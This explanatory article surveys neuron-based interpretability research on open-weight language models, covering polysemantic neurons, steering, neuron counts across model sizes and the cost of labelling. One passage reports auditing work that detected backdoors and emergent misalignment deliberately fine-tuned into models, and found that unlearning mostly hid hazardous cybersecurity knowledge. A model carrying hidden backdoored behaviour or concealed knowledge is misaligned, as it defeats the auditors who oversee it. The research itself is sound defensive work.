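One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B activates on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the activating text did not mention John.

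In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The original worry was about which inputs activate a neuron, and by that standard the John neuron is still polysemantic. A researcher who used it to detect discussion of the Bible would also find discussion of hacking. The lens could also miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

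They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, a researcher can interpret neurons from different layers in the same terms, whereas SAEs trained separately on each layer have separate lists of latents.

Facts were harder to isolate, because making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could follow how the model recalled it but could not expect to find a single neuron that stored it.

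### Neurons as detectors and controls

SAEs had often lost to simpler methods on practical tasks, so being readable would not be enough for neurons to replace SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promoted. Neither method required training a dictionary or labeling examples for the task.

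The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. If the steering result holds on other tasks, it weakens the case for training an SAE just to steer a model, since the model already has neurons.

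Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for hidden behaviours, such as backdoors and emergent misalignment, that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned into models. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This method requires both versions of the model, which outsiders often have for open-weight models.

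In their other case study, they examined public models trained with unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and try to recover the knowledge.

### The number of neurons in larger models

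On 28 November, 18 days after the companion paper, inneratom-ai published measurements from 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the increase in loss within 2.9 per cent, rather than fixing the number of neurons in advance.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token still rose sharply.

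| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A dictionary gives a shorter but less exact account of a model's activations than neurons do. The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 27B average about 4,600 per layer, while Llama Scope's SAEs use about 50 latents per token. However, substituting one of those SAEs at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss by 0.162. The neuron test removes activations from every layer and allows an increase of only 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.

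The study measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether each neuron has a single function, so it does not refute Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent. The team plans a labelling study to test that figure. The team credits Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to the model.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look clean partly because of the router, which decides which experts process each token. If an expert receives only similar tokens, its neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The team has not repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the objection may not apply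 to Goodfire's result.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a conference paper, also compared the two designs and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata, by contrast, found the two designs roughly similar. If the conference paper is right, results from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may be too optimistic for dense models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which many outside researchers still study. *The Expert Strikes Back* suggests interpreting whole experts instead of neurons. Its researchers automatically labelled hundreds of experts and found that many handle narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

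Outsiders could make these checks in a few weeks because they had the weights of every model involved. They recounted the active neurons in the same Qwen model Goodfire used.

### Why clean neurons would not settle the matter

Even if every neuron had one clear function, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, each adding its own vector to a stream of 5,376 numbers. These vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap. Attention heads also write to the stream, and interpreting neurons doesn't explain what the heads do. Neurons could therefore replace transcoders more easily than SAEs trained on the residual stream or on attention outputs.

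The useful unit may instead be a small group of neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva build features from neurons that work together, rather than learning directions from scratch as an SAE does. Such features would stay tied to the model's own neurons and could represent concepts that no single neuron does.

Setting weak activations to zero shows which neurons the model can do without, but a researcher still has to work out how the remaining ones produce the answer. An explanation can also look convincing for the wrong reasons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed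 photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis showed "activity" linked to the emotions in the photographs because it involved many statistical tests with no correction for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a specific alternative.

One alternative explanation is that any direction in the same layer would look as clean as a neuron. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of modes. Running the description tests on an untrained copy of Qwen would be another useful comparison.

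The choice of text also matters, because a description that works on ordinary web text could fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but argued that safety research needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters called for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely, and proposed that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Goodfire's findings apply to closed models, whose architectures may be different.

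### The cost of labelling every neuron

Using neurons avoids training a dictionary, but somebody still has to label them, which can take a lot of work even when the labels cover only their effect on the answer to one question. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3 8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. It retried incoherent replies at lower strengths, so it needed about 1.9 million replies in total. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, with no human check. In 34,220 cases, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

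The cost of labelling Kimi K2's neurons in the ordinary way can be roughly estimated from EleutherAI's 2024 prices for SAE latents, which were about $200 per million labels and $5,880 per million checks by detection. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, and each SwiGLU neuron has three vectors of that length, or 21,504 weights. Nearly all of the model's trillion parameters belong to such neurons, so it has about 46 million of them.

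| Model | Neurons | Poles to label | Labelling | Checking by detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 442,000 | 885,000 | $180 | $5,200 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3 million | 2.7 million | $530 | $16,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 46 million | 93 million | $19,000 | $550,000 |

These prices are for labels written from a few dozen passages. Goodfire's agents run experiments on each neuron, which is likely to cost much more. At ten cents per pole, for example, running them on Kimi K2 would cost $9.3 million.

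Researchers also have to run the model to find the passages. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, processing 10 billion tokens would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or $4,300 at the lower H100 price. Recording neurons inside every expert would probably be slower than Goodfire's job, which copied the residual stream at one layer. Researchers might also need more text to collect enough examples for neurons in experts that the router seldom selects.

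A researcher interested in one behaviour doesn't need labels for the whole model. Labelling the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs for a typical token would cost about $57 at EleutherAI's price, and checking those labels would cost about $1,700 more.
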